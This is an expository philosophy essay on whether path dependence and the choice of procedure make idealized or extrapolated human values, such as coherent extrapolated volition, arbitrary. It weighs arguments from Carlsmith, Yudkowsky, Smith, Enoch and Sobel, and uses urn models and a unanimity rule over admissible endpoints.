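# Arbitrariness in extrapolating human values: lost authority or tolerable indeterminacy

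## Idealized values as a target and where arbitrariness enters

Idealized values are the values a person or group would hold after some process of improvement, such as learning the relevant facts, thinking for longer, or talking things through with others. Philosophers have used them to explain what it is for something to be valuable to someone. People who worry about very powerful artificial intelligence have used them to address the more practical question of what goal builders should give a machine that could reshape the world in line with that goal. An idealized-value target is a goal defined by what people would value after a specified process of improvement. An idealization procedure is that process, and an endpoint is the set of values that one run of it finally yields.

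The endpoint of idealizing someone's values may depend on details that seem like they shouldn't matter, such as which of several reasonable procedures someone picked, which argument came up first, or a chance meeting. People disagree about whether this dependence deprives the endpoint of its authority or is a tolerable indeterminacy.

### Why not use the values people have now?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A fulfills his request but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and uses the word volition for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was, and he will regret choosing A.

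An AI that obeyed present wishes would make this mistake wherever people are wrong about the facts, and it would also keep their current moral views in place. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence and told it what they valued, it might have kept optimizing for glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have had no way to undo it. Letting the AI's values drift at random would be no better, since many changes aren't improvements. So the builders need a rule for which changes count, and the natural candidates are changes people would make themselves if they learned a fact, heard more arguments or understood their own motives.

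The box is an easy case, because one missing fact separates the actual Fred from the Fred who chooses well. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone asks what he would want the code of a benevolent AI to be. To answer, Fred needs years of education. He has to settle moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and he may need to become smarter. Yudkowsky grants that versions of Fred who experienced different chance events over those years would probably write different AIs. The diamond determined which choice was right in the first case, but it isn't clear that anything does so here.

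### A proposal and a theory

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought and grown further, where those wishes agree. The condition "knew more" covers cases like Fred choosing the wrong box because he doesn't know which one holds the diamond. "Thought faster" covers cases where Fred would have found a better plan with another week to think. The condition that we were more the people we wish we were covers cases like Fred's plan to kill Steve. Fred tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. He believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified by the plan if he had less hatred. CEV also extrapolates people growing up together, because imagining someone making every decision alone in a padded cell would be a poor way to predict who they would become.

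The word "coherent" adds the condition that people's extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a faint and confused one held by 60%. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes would oppose being turned into paperclips, while their wishes about pizza toppings would vary widely, so the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone.

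Idealizing subjectivism, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it in *On the limits of idealized values*, is the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, *and because*, the agent would have certain attitudes towards it (desires, commitments, endorsements and the like) after undergoing some idealization procedure. The "and because" distinguishes this from the view that value is independent of anyone's mind. Someone with that view could agree that a perfectly informed person would value all and only the valuable things, since seeing which things are valuable is part of being perfectly informed. Idealizing subjectivists think instead that the idealized attitudes make those things valuable.

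One can accept either of these without the other. A believer in objective value might still back CEV because it seems fair, or because people who disagree about morals could agree to it in advance. Arbital compares such people to two scientists who disagree about the electron's mass but can still agree on a method for settling it. And an idealizing subjectivist might think CEV far too dangerous to build. Arbitrariness also raises a different problem for each. If CEV has several possible endpoints, its builders have to ask whether each would be good enough, and fair enough, to act on. If idealizing subjectivism has several, some questions about what a person should value may have no answer, because on this view no fact beyond the endpoints makes one of them correct.

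### Where the arbitrariness comes from

Procedural arbitrariness means that the endpoint depends on features of the procedure, or of how it is run, that are no better justified than their alternatives. It can come from the choice of procedure, accidental details of a particular run, or conflicts that remain once all the facts are known.

Arbitrariness can enter through the choice of procedure. Many philosophers picture moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, a stable state in which someone's particular judgments and general principles fit together. This requires deciding how much a simple principle should count against a persistent intuition. Other versions imagine copies of a person debating, which requires choosing how many copies there are, how long they debate, and what voting rules they use. Carlsmith argues that the facts about the world don't make any one of these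 procedures privileged, an argument the next section examines.

Even under a fixed procedure, reflection can be path dependent, meaning that the same person with the same available information can reach different endpoints depending on the order or circumstances of reflection. In Carlsmith's version, you eventually read every novel and have every experience, but reading one novel before another leads you to a very different endpoint. Ordinary life is often path dependent too. In his example, you happen to meet Suzy, a fan of the Stoics, and go with her to Delaware, where she is headed for medical training. Before long you are reading Seneca and spending your evenings with libertarians.

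Earlier steps in reflection could, however, affect later ones without changing where reflection ends up. In *Path Dependence*, the social scientist Scott Page (2006) distinguishes processes in which history affects what happens next from those in which it affects the long-run outcome. According to an account he cites, eligible men in early Stuart England took turns in elected office. Who held a seat at a given time depended on who had held it before, but in the long run each man held it about equally often.

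Conflicts among a person's values are a deeper source of arbitrariness. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, thinks it fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the cases. These views are inconsistent, and Carlsmith stipulates that Giovanni would give up the claim that there is no difference. Without that stipulation, Giovanni might learn everything there is to know about suits, children and charities and be no closer to knowing which view to drop. If people can't work out what to want for its own sake from incomplete knowledge of the world, it is hard to see how they could from complete knowledge.

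Removing chance wouldn't fix this. A program that always starts from the same random seed returns the same endpoint every time, but there may still be no reason to prefer the way it settled Giovanni's conflict over the alternatives.

This differs from ordinary ignorance, where the answer is fixed before anyone finds it, as the diamond was in box B before anyone looked. An article on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, treats rightness in a similar way. In its account, "right" names a fixed logical constant for a given person at a given moment, the output of extrapolating that person's mind. Nobody can run the extrapolation, so moral uncertainty is like being unsure of a digit of pi that nobody has computed.

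But this picture requires a single function to run. Suppose several functions are equally good ways of spelling out "extrapolating that person's mind", and they return different outputs. Then the answer is indeterminate rather than merely unknown, because there is no fact about which output is correct. More computing power would reduce our ignorance of what each function returns and show how much the outputs differ, but it would not remove the indeterminacy.

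In 2004, Yudkowsky offered rough tools for some of this, which he described as ad hoc. *Spread* is how unpredictable, intractable or random an extrapolated volition is, as when the best prediction is that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. He agrees as soon as he hears it at short distance, after long education and argument at medium distance, and finds it incomprehensible at long distance.

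These measures determine how boldly the AI should act. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle are too large, a young AI should suspend itself or call a programmer rather than guess.

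Muddle, spread, and distance correspond only loosely to the sources of arbitrariness. Muddle measures unresolved conflict. Spread measures chance variation between runs of the extrapolation, but it also counts outcomes that are fixed and merely unknown, so a high spread could reflect either indeterminacy or ignorance. Distance is separate from indeterminacy, since an endpoint could be perfectly determinate and still baffle the person whose values were extrapolated. None of the three measures arbitrariness in the choice of procedure, because someone has to choose a procedure before there is any output to measure.

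### A model: the Pólya urn

Reflection can settle down without having found anything, as a simple model from probability theory, the Pólya urn, illustrates. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same colour. In a simplified picture of reflection, the colours are two outlooks between which a person starts out evenly torn, and each consideration she happens to dwell on makes similar ones more likely to come to mind.

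After two draws the urn holds four balls. Drawing red twice has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so does drawing blue twice. Red then blue has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, as does blue then red, so drawing one of each also has probability 1/3. The urn is therefore equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls. The undergraduate textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) proves the general case. Any sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has probability $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, whatever the order. There are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so each possible number of red balls has probability $1/(n+1)$.

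Within a single run, the share of red balls settles, and in the textbook's simulations it hardly moves after the first hundred draws or so. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the distribution of the final share for any starting mix, which implies that an urn with 70 red and 30 blue balls will end up within about nine percentage points of 70% red roughly 19 times in 20. But across runs that begin with one ball of each colour, the final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so one run in five settles between 40% and 60% red. Two independent runs end about 33 percentage points apart on average, and half the time one ends mostly red and the other mostly blue.

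Reaching stable values through reflection therefore doesn't show that reflecting again from the same starting point would lead to similar ones. Someone who has reflected until no further argument changes her values has evidence that her reflection is over, but no evidence yet that a second attempt would have ended in a similar place.

As Page points out, the state of a Pólya urn depends on how many balls of each colour have been drawn and not on their order, so it models the effect of chance events better than the effect of reading the same books in a different sequence. Self-reinforcement also doesn't always lead to different endpoints, because a slight but steady pull the other way is enough to make them agree. In a variant called Friedman's urn, each draw also adds some balls of the opposite colour. Pemantle notes that even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one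 of the other, the proportion of each colour converges to one half with probability one.

But with those numbers, an early lead for one colour halves on average only after the number of draws has grown by a factor of about $10^{150}$. A proof that reflection converges in the limit could therefore be correct but useless to anyone who has to stop reflecting at some point.

Moral judgment seems to be path dependent over a single sitting. In five studies with 1,023 participants, Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, found that the order of two life-or-death cases changed people's verdicts on one case but not the other. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, the rate of cost–benefit choices rose from 51.8% to 68.2% among participants for whom such choices turned out well, and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% among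 those for whom following moral rules turned out well. These were quick decisions, though, and long reflection might remove the effects or compound them.

Suppose the same person could have reached quite different endpoints depending on accidents such as which novel they read first. One position holds that each endpoint then lacks authority, meaning the standing to settle what someone should value or do, because there is no reason to defer to one verdict when reading the other novel first would have produced the opposite verdict with just as good a claim. The rival position replaces the single correct endpoint with an acceptable range, a set of endpoints good enough to act on whether or not any of them is best. Yudkowsky leans this way and is content with several endpoints as long as each would be a good place to live. On this view, it is not troubling that someone reaches one endpoint in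 the range rather than another by accident.

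## The argument that arbitrary procedures have no authority

The view that an arbitrary endpoint lacks authority rests on an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Something is valuable for a person because she would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealization procedure.
2. Not every procedure that changes her attitudes will do. An endpoint has authority only if it comes from a privileged procedure, meaning one that is better justified than its rivals.
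3. Rival procedures, and different runs of the same procedure, lead to different endpoints.
4. Nothing independent of those endpoints makes one procedure or run better justified than the others.
5. So no endpoint has authority.

Most of the material for this argument comes from Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, although idealizing subjectivism had been roughly his best guess about ethics. His conclusion is more cautious than the one above. He thinks that, without some strong empirical assumptions, idealized values can't provide the single privileged standard people hope for.

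The first premise is just idealizing subjectivism, and the claim that different procedures lead to different endpoints is partly empirical. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether anything could give one procedure more authority than the others.

Some agents wouldn't need an idealization procedure. Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" into a dedicated slot in its architecture. Anyone making Clippy smarter and better informed could check the slot and reject any upgrade that changed it. Carlsmith assumes humans have no such slot. Our beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and the procedure has to turn them into something that could do the slot's job. On this view, a person's values are whatever the procedure produces, and there is no right answer until it finishes. So we can't require it to leave her values unchanged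 or to reach the right answer.

Some procedures clearly have no authority. Enough rewiring could make anyone want to eat as many bricks as possible, but that wouldn't make eating bricks valuable for the person they are now.

### Galaxy Joe and the egoist novel

Carlsmith thinks a person with full information would be more like a god, though philosophers often write as if an ordinary person could get there with a bit more reading. He therefore imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, in which light bounces in complicated patterns between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it's kind of like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is "no".

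Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he can see its appeal for himself. Galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a mistake of "truly ridiculous severity".

By stipulation, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same procedure. But his agreement wouldn't settle whether the procedure had shown him something precious or turned him into an alien who started out as Joe. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a long-distance extrapolation, so galaxy Joe can't help by explaining himself.

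The story has only one galaxy Joe, so it gives a reason to doubt, even without path dependence, that being someone's only endpoint would be enough for authority. If there were several galaxy Joes, each with a different ideal world, the present Joe would have this doubt about all of them and would also have to choose between them.

Carlsmith's other cases are closer to ordinary life. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Before reading it, she is inclined to call the change brainwashing, but she knows that afterwards she would call it insight. Predicting both reactions doesn't help her decide whether her idealization procedure should include the novel.

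One possible test, that persuasion is illegitimate if it would have worked whatever its content, seems both too broad and too narrow. It rules out an orator who could convince people of anything, and he would be a suspicious source of values. But it also rules out people's attachment to whichever town they grow up in, which few would call brainwashing, and it misses the egoist novel, which works because of what is in it. Moreover, a common reason for distrusting the orator is that his power to persuade has nothing to do with whether he is right, which presupposes that there is something to be right about.

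### Can anything privilege a procedure?

Carlsmith considers three things that might: facts that hold regardless of the person's attitudes, her actual attitudes, and her idealized attitudes.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that is privileged whatever the person thinks of it. Its purpose is clear when someone has a settled goal but is wrong about the facts. For example, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot built by aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness.

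But idealizers want to correct more than instrumental mistakes. Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer, and wishes she didn't. Cindy tries to increase average happiness, and would switch to total happiness if she learned more about what her current view implies. Carlsmith lists eight cases, including these, to show why idealizing is attractive, and Alfred's is basically the only one straightforwardly about avoiding instrumental mistakes.

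A better reason to privilege full information is that a fully informed person can't have overlooked any facts, so the remaining choice is hers. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, but he points out that one could also start with a dog called Fido and build a fully informed, galaxy-brained former Fido. It would be strange to ask this being whether to euthanize Fido. If its answer has no special authority about Fido, we need to explain why galaxy Joe's answer has authority about Joe.

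Full information also leaves conflicts like Giovanni's unresolved, so the procedure needs further rules. Carlsmith considers borrowing rules that work in subjects where we can check the answers. If simplicity is a virtue in physics, perhaps it is also one in ethics. But suppose simplicity is a virtue in physics because the physical truth is often simple. Idealizing subjectivists can't give the same reason in ethics, because they don't think there is an independent ethical truth for simplicity to match. They have the same trouble explaining why people should deliberate calmly rather than in the heat of the moment, or what would count as an evaluative bias. These requirements may well be attractive, but that seems to be because of values we already have.

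Perhaps the person's actual attitudes should pick the procedure. CEV partly does this by extrapolating people as they would be if they were more the people they wished they were. But people can be as conflicted about procedures as about anything else. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting rule, and so can't settle the disagreement by voting with the best rule.

His example is Bob, whose choice of a panel of inner representatives to debate his values would depend on the weather, his breakfast, and the order in which he had read certain books. We could ask Bob which of these situations best represents his real plan for working out his values, but his answer might depend on the weather too, which would make the choice of procedure itself path dependent.

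Even a person with clear views about procedures would have to explain why those views should override her other attitudes. Suppose Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer, but also wants not to want this. Most of us are glad if the second desire overrides the first, but both are desires, and the second doesn't obviously have more authority just because it is about the first.

This approach also makes her views about procedures infallible, because she judges everything else by them and has no standard for judging them. But someone who discovers that her favourite method of reflection would make her give up a value she cherishes might reasonably conclude that the method is flawed. And some people would happily choose a method that locks in their present beliefs before they have learned much.

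It would be circular to reply that those people wouldn't choose that method if they were more idealized, since we were trying to find out what counts as more idealized. One way to break the circle would be to accept any procedure that people approve of after going through it.

Carlsmith objects that this test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips will be glad it happened, because it led her to devote herself to paperclips, and she may describe it as seeing the light.

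The test rules out some procedures. For example, someone might deliberate in a rage and conclude that nobody should deliberate in a rage. But if ten procedures give a person ten different sets of values, and under each set she would approve of the procedure that produced it, the test rules out none of the ten procedures.

In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, one reader suggested improving a person in small steps, with each improved version of her approving the next change. This stays closer to what she cares about now than a single leap would, and Carlsmith agreed that it is a reasonable version of the process to defer to. But it doesn't seem to select a single endpoint. Each draw from a Pólya urn also changes the mix only slightly, yet two urns that begin alike can end up with very different mixes. Similarly, a person might approve of every small change along either of two diverging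 paths.

There is also no obvious place to stop checking. Suppose value is whatever Joe would want if ten copies of him thought for a thousand years, and ten more thought for a thousand years about each step of their reasoning. Why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? Carlsmith says that choosing a procedure this way feels like a game of naming the largest number.

Arbitrariness is a bigger problem for idealizing subjectivism than for a project like CEV. A builder who wants a process wiser than we are can stop when more checking isn't worth the effort. But if the output of the process is supposed to *make* things valuable, an arbitrary stopping point makes what is valuable arbitrary too.

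### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic problem in "Why Idealize?" (2005). He asked why someone who thinks that attitudes make things valuable should want to improve the attitudes first. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) recounts Enoch's example of a watch. We charge the battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a watch with a dying battery would be just as correct as any other. Similarly, if our desires determine what is good for us, it's unclear what correcting them would fix.

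Idealizers could say that idealized desires give more plausible answers than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but thinks it isn't enough, since in principle many different theories would give the same answers. Idealizers could also point out that we ordinarily trust informed desires more than uninformed ones. Enoch explains this trust by saying that we implicitly believe in independent facts about value and think information helps us detect them.

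Enoch makes an exception for theories that openly propose to revise our ordinary way of thinking about value, which he concedes are more defensible. This concession is significant because, as Sobel notes, many prominent idealizers presented their theories this way.

Sobel's own answer, which he defends for theories of well-being, is that idealizing gives a person an accurate idea of what her options would be like. For example, testers trying to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best could clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that leftover toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They could also run the test double-blind. They could do all this without anyone knowing beforehand which flavour ought to win.

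The test does track an independent fact, namely what each flavour is like for her, but this isn't a fact about value. In Sobel's view, if she would lose a desire once she knew what the option was really like, she only wanted the option as she had falsely imagined it.

Sobel quotes Arthur Ripstein, who held that we can't choose between idealizations without looking at their results and so relying on an independent standard. Ice cream tasting seems to be a counterexample. We can tell, without looking at which flavour wins, that tasting with a clean palate is a better procedure than tasting with toothpaste in your mouth. This partly answers the claim that nothing independent selects among procedures. Some order effects are therefore errors, and a good idealization procedure would remove them.

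But many order effects can't be removed as the taste of toothpaste can. Sobel mentions an argument from his earlier work that no one could have an accurate idea of all her possible first kisses, because after a few of them she is no longer someone who has never kissed anyone. Coming first is part of what the experience is like, so no palate cleanser would help. An accurate idea of the options also won't settle conflicts of principle. Giovanni could know exactly what it would be like to own the suit and to save the child, and still not know which of his three claims to drop.

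Enoch also argues that because subjectivists want a person's good to be connected to who she actually is, their natural starting point is her actual desires. Sobel replies that we don't usually feel alienated from the desires we would have if we knew more. Visitors who ask locals which restaurants are good don't worry that the preferences they'd form after hearing the answer would be foreign to them. Sobel's reply seems right about restaurants, but it is much less clear that it extends to galaxy Joe, whose preferences the present Joe can't understand even when he hears about them.

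Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Kauppinen raises a different objection in *Fittingness and Idealization*, arguing that Sobel's answer covers at most one aspect of what is good for a person and can't be extended to moral or aesthetic value.

Kauppinen proposes a different rationale, taken from David Hume and Adam Smith. Acting on our immediate reactions causes problems that we ourselves recognize as problems. We quarrel, get bored, choose garish wallpaper, and see our marriages break down. On his account, a perspective is ideal if adopting it is the most reliable way to avoid a problem of this kind. The perspective of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator is ideal for preventing conflict between people, and that of an experienced, unprejudiced critic is ideal for getting pleasure from art.

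Kauppinen accepts that ideal critics might still disagree, as when a work thrills a young woman but irritates an old man. He thinks there would then be a standard for each kind of critic, and that we would still have good reason to correct our first reactions. So his account explains why we should idealize, and it counts against procedures that leave us quarrelling or bored. But two procedures might solve the same problem equally well and lead to different values, and his account would then give us no reason to prefer either.

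### Michael Smith's demand for convergence

Idealizing subjectivism lets people have different endpoints, since it only concerns what is valuable relative to each person. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith made the stronger claim that something is desirable for its own sake only if everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would want it. On his view, our reasons for action depend on what is desirable in this sense, so if their desires didn't converge, we would have no such reasons.

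In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains where the argument failed. He had required desires to be well informed, suitably general, and part of a coherent and unified set. But people can meet these conditions and still want very different things, so what is desirable would depend on whose desires we happened to consult. The convergence requirement was supposed to remove this arbitrariness.

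Smith required convergence among all possible beings whose desires are immune to criticism, not just among actual people. Suppose all actual people wanted only as much pleasure as possible. They would agree, but there could have been people who all wanted something else, and if agreement among actual people were enough, the moral facts would then have been different. A single path-dependent person could show that Smith's requirement isn't met, if she could reach two conflicting sets of desires and neither was open to criticism.

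In 1994 Smith expected moral arguments to improve as religious thinking declined and people got better at critical thinking, and he expected ideal reasoners to end up agreeing. He now thinks his case for this failed, and he explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent at philosophy, but Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, even though each carefully considers the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them.

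If two reasoners reach different conclusions, we can't say that the mistaken one started from false premises about what is desirable, because convergence among reasoners was supposed to establish what is desirable. Smith's earlier answer was that reasoners who go wrong are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never managed to define these without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach.

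Smith still believes in moral requirements that apply to every reflective agent, but he now tries to derive them from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A good parasite, for instance, is good at living off its host. Smith thinks agents have such a standard too, based on their capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy their desires in it. He thinks moral requirements follow from this standard.

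If this works, the fourth premise of the authority argument is false, because the nature of agency would favour some endpoints over others. But Clippy might be extremely good at learning about the world and filling it with paperclips. Smith has to show that Clippy is still defective *as an agent*, and anyone who doubts that facts can select values will probably doubt this step too.

### If reflection only detects values

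The argument so far has been constitutive, in that it targets the view that idealized attitudes make things valuable. An evidential version applies to people who think that value is independent of anyone's attitudes and that reflection is a way of finding out about it. Enoch's watch example is no problem for them, because they can idealize attitudes for the same reason one charges a watch's battery, which is to get a more accurate reading.

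But path dependence is a problem for them, because it shows that reflection is unreliable. Suppose a person could reflect many times from the same starting point with the same information, and she concluded in half of the runs that an action was right and in the other half that it was wrong. These verdicts can't both be true, so at most half of the runs are correct. If the split were 70 to 30, at most 70% would be. Someone who knew that the split was even, and had no reason to think her own run was better than the others, shouldn't be confident in her verdict just because she reached it by reflection.

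Agreement between runs wouldn't prove that they were reliable, since they could all make the same mistake. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every possible Joe on the way to full information, even though it is in some sense wrong. Someone who believes in independent value can easily make sense of this possibility, but it is harder for an idealizing subjectivist, who has no standard besides the endpoints by which to call the infected Joes wrong.

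The two versions also call for different responses to an even split, because on the evidential version there is still a right answer that a better way of reflecting might find, while on the constitutive version there may be none. An unreliable way of reflecting can still be the best one available. In the discussion under his essay, Carlsmith says he used to think that even if value is independent of us, whatever idealization we were going to do would be our best chance of finding the truth. He has since become more sceptical that "just do your idealization procedure" picks out anything well defined.

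### From no unique endpoint to no authority

Suppose that the first four premises are true. It still doesn't follow that idealized values have no authority on any question.

Suppose a person has a hundred possible endpoints and nothing favours any one of them. Under fifty of them, she should fill the world with galaxy Joe's machines, and under the other fifty, she should fill it with puppies. Under all hundred, she shouldn't spend her life eating bricks. Whether she should build the machines or breed the puppies depends on an arbitrary choice of endpoint. But that arbitrariness can't undermine the conclusion about bricks, because that conclusion is the same whichever endpoint she picks.

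The second premise attaches authority to whole endpoints, which obscures the possibility that the verdicts they share settle some questions even if no endpoint has the standing to settle every question. Carlsmith allows for this when he says that eating bricks would be a mistake for him because none of his remotely plausible idealized selves are into it.

Endpoints that resolve a conflict differently can still all imply that the conflict exists. Some of Giovanni's endpoints might drop his claim about the drowning child and others his claim about the suit, but he can't keep all three claims under any procedure that requires consistency.

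One might object that whether the endpoints agree depends on which procedures we count. If we count rewiring, then some procedure leads people to favour eating bricks, and there may be nothing that all the endpoints have in common. So we need a reason to exclude rewiring, and the fourth premise seems to imply that there isn't one.

This is a serious objection, but excluding some procedures requires much less than selecting a single best one. Sobel's test excludes procedures that give people a false impression of their options, without assuming anything about which option is valuable. It doesn't exclude everything we would like it to, since someone could be rewired to love eating bricks while knowing exactly what eating them is like. To exclude that, we may have to rely on the person's present attitudes. This is less worrying than relying on them to select a procedure, because they may be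 too conflicted for that and still be clear enough to reject rewiring. The egoist novel is a harder case. If she can't tell whether to count it, the questions on which it would change her mind remain unsettled.

The Galaxy Joe case raises a different doubt. If one incomprehensible descendant has no authority over the present Joe, it isn't obvious why a hundred who agreed would have any. Carlsmith thinks a person could reject her idealized self even if every procedure led to it. But this doubt would be just as strong if there were only one endpoint, so it doesn't depend on arbitrariness. Arbitrariness removes the authority of idealized values on questions where the acceptable procedures disagree, and the number of such questions depends on how far people's endpoints would diverge.

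## The argument that a range of acceptable endpoints is enough

In 2004 Yudkowsky considered the possibility that CEV has no single endpoint, and wasn't very worried about it. The programmers have to write what he calls an initial dynamic, a first attempt at defining how to extrapolate people's wishes. The system then uses this definition to work out which definition people would prefer. Different reasonable first attempts might all lead to the same final definition, or to several, each the best by its own standards. The system could check whether one of these obviously stands out. If none does, Yudkowsky's response is "okay. Whatever", as long as people end up in a nice place to live.

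He also accepts that tiny accidents might decide between them. The programmers' choices could have a huge effect on humanity's future, but so could a bird chirping outside their window or a few lines spoken by a character in an anime. He started thinking about extrapolated wishes when he read Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. If the program needs random starting numbers, he proposes to roll thirteen six-sided dice and then auction them on eBay as the dice that determined the fate of the human species. If people turn out to agree on a different starting number, the system can switch to it.

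The argument behind this attitude is roughly as follows. A set of values can be good enough to act on without being the best one. Reasonable idealization procedures mostly lead to endpoints that are good enough. If several endpoints are good enough, it doesn't matter much that chance determines which one people reach. So people can act on whichever one they reach.

Something can clearly be good enough without being best. Hardly anyone insists on finding the best possible doctor before taking medical advice. But the claim that reasonable procedures mostly lead to good enough endpoints needs a standard for "good enough". That standard can't be whether the people who reach an endpoint approve of it, since brainwashing can produce approval too. So the argument depends almost entirely on Yudkowsky's condition that the result be a nice place to live, and someone has to judge whether it is.

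### Vague but usable

Carlsmith argues near the end of *On the limits of idealized values* that the various procedures might converge, and that it might not matter if they don't. Many useful words are vague. Nobody can say exactly how little hair makes someone bald, but some people really are bald. "Valuable for Joe" could be vague in the same way, with clear cases on both sides and unclear ones in between.

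Moral words seem to work like this. Gamester points out in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* that some actions are clearly permissible, some clearly aren't, and some are borderline. Gamester thinks this is a solvable problem for expressivists, who hold that moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts. They have to explain how a borderline claim differs from a clear one in whether it is true. Idealizing subjectivists can simply say that a claim about what is valuable for someone is borderline when her endpoints differ on it.

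Carlsmith counts eating bricks among the clear cases because hardly any of his possible idealized selves would favour it. He also suggests he might be right to defer to basically all of them, despite their differences, because any of them would perhaps create a better world, from his present perspective, than he would without further reflection.

This sets a fairly low bar, since an endpoint only has to improve on what an ignorant and muddled person would do now, and many very different endpoints could do that. Clearing it makes an endpoint worth deferring to, but doesn't make the value judgments reached there true. Carlsmith says that a vague gesture towards something more ideal than ourselves may be good enough in practical contexts, but that his own inquiry isn't practical. Someone building an AI could accept his suggestion and stop there, but an idealizing subjectivist would still have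 to say what is valuable when the endpoints conflict.

### The agreement rule

Philosophers who study vagueness standardly express this by considering all the reasonable ways of making a vague word precise. A man with no hair is determinately bald because he counts as bald on all of them. If a man with thinning hair counts as bald on only some, there is no fact about whether he is bald.

The same rule works for endpoints. An endpoint is admissible if nothing rules it out. Option $x$ is determinately better than option $y$ exactly when $x$ scores higher on every admissible endpoint. In symbols, this means $u_e(x) > u_e(y)$ for every $e$ in $E$, where $E$ is the set of admissible endpoints and $u_e(x)$ is the score of $x$ on endpoint $e$. If $x$ scores higher on some admissible endpoints and $y$ scores higher on others, it is unsettled which is better.

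In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams argues that a tool for words like "bald" also suits a person torn between values she cares about. In his view, deciding between conflicting values is a case of deciding when it is indeterminate what to do. The philosopher Ruth Chang identified the basic features of choices between conflicting values, and Williams argues that exactly the same features appear in cases of indeterminacy where no values conflict. If that's right, Giovanni's trouble with the suit and the drowning child has the same structure as a borderline case of baldness, though it is much more painful.

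Suppose a person has three admissible endpoints and can bring about one of four worlds. P is the world of happy puppies. A and B are projects that different galaxy Joes might favour but the present Joe can't understand. In the last world, everyone eats bricks. The worlds score as follows under each endpoint.

| | P | A | B | Bricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint 1 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Endpoint 2 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
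| Endpoint 3 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 0 |

Bricks come last on every endpoint, so each of the other worlds is determinately better than bricks. A scores higher than B on endpoints 1 and 3 but lower on endpoint 2, and because the rule requires unanimity, this two-to-one majority leaves the comparison unsettled. The comparisons of P with A and with B are also unsettled, so the rule excludes only bricks and leaves the other three worlds unranked relative to each other.

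That doesn't make the three equally good. If A and B were equally good, a slightly improved A would be better than B. But if we add one point to A on every endpoint, it still scores only 41 on endpoint 2, where B scores 100, so it remains unsettled which is better. The choice can also be important even though it is unsettled. A person who gets A when endpoint 2 would have led to B loses 60 points by the standards of endpoint 2.

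### Any endpoint's favourite, or something acceptable on all of them

Suppose a world is good enough by an endpoint's standards if it scores at least 50. Only P reaches 50 on all three endpoints. A falls short on endpoint 2, and B on endpoint 1.

People who say they would be happy with any of several endpoints could mean that it's fine to run one procedure and create whichever world its endpoint ranks highest. Depending on the run, this leads to A or B, and never to bricks, but the resulting world always falls short by the standards of another endpoint with an equally good claim to authority. Or they could mean that we should look for a world that is good enough by the standards of every endpoint, which here means choosing P.

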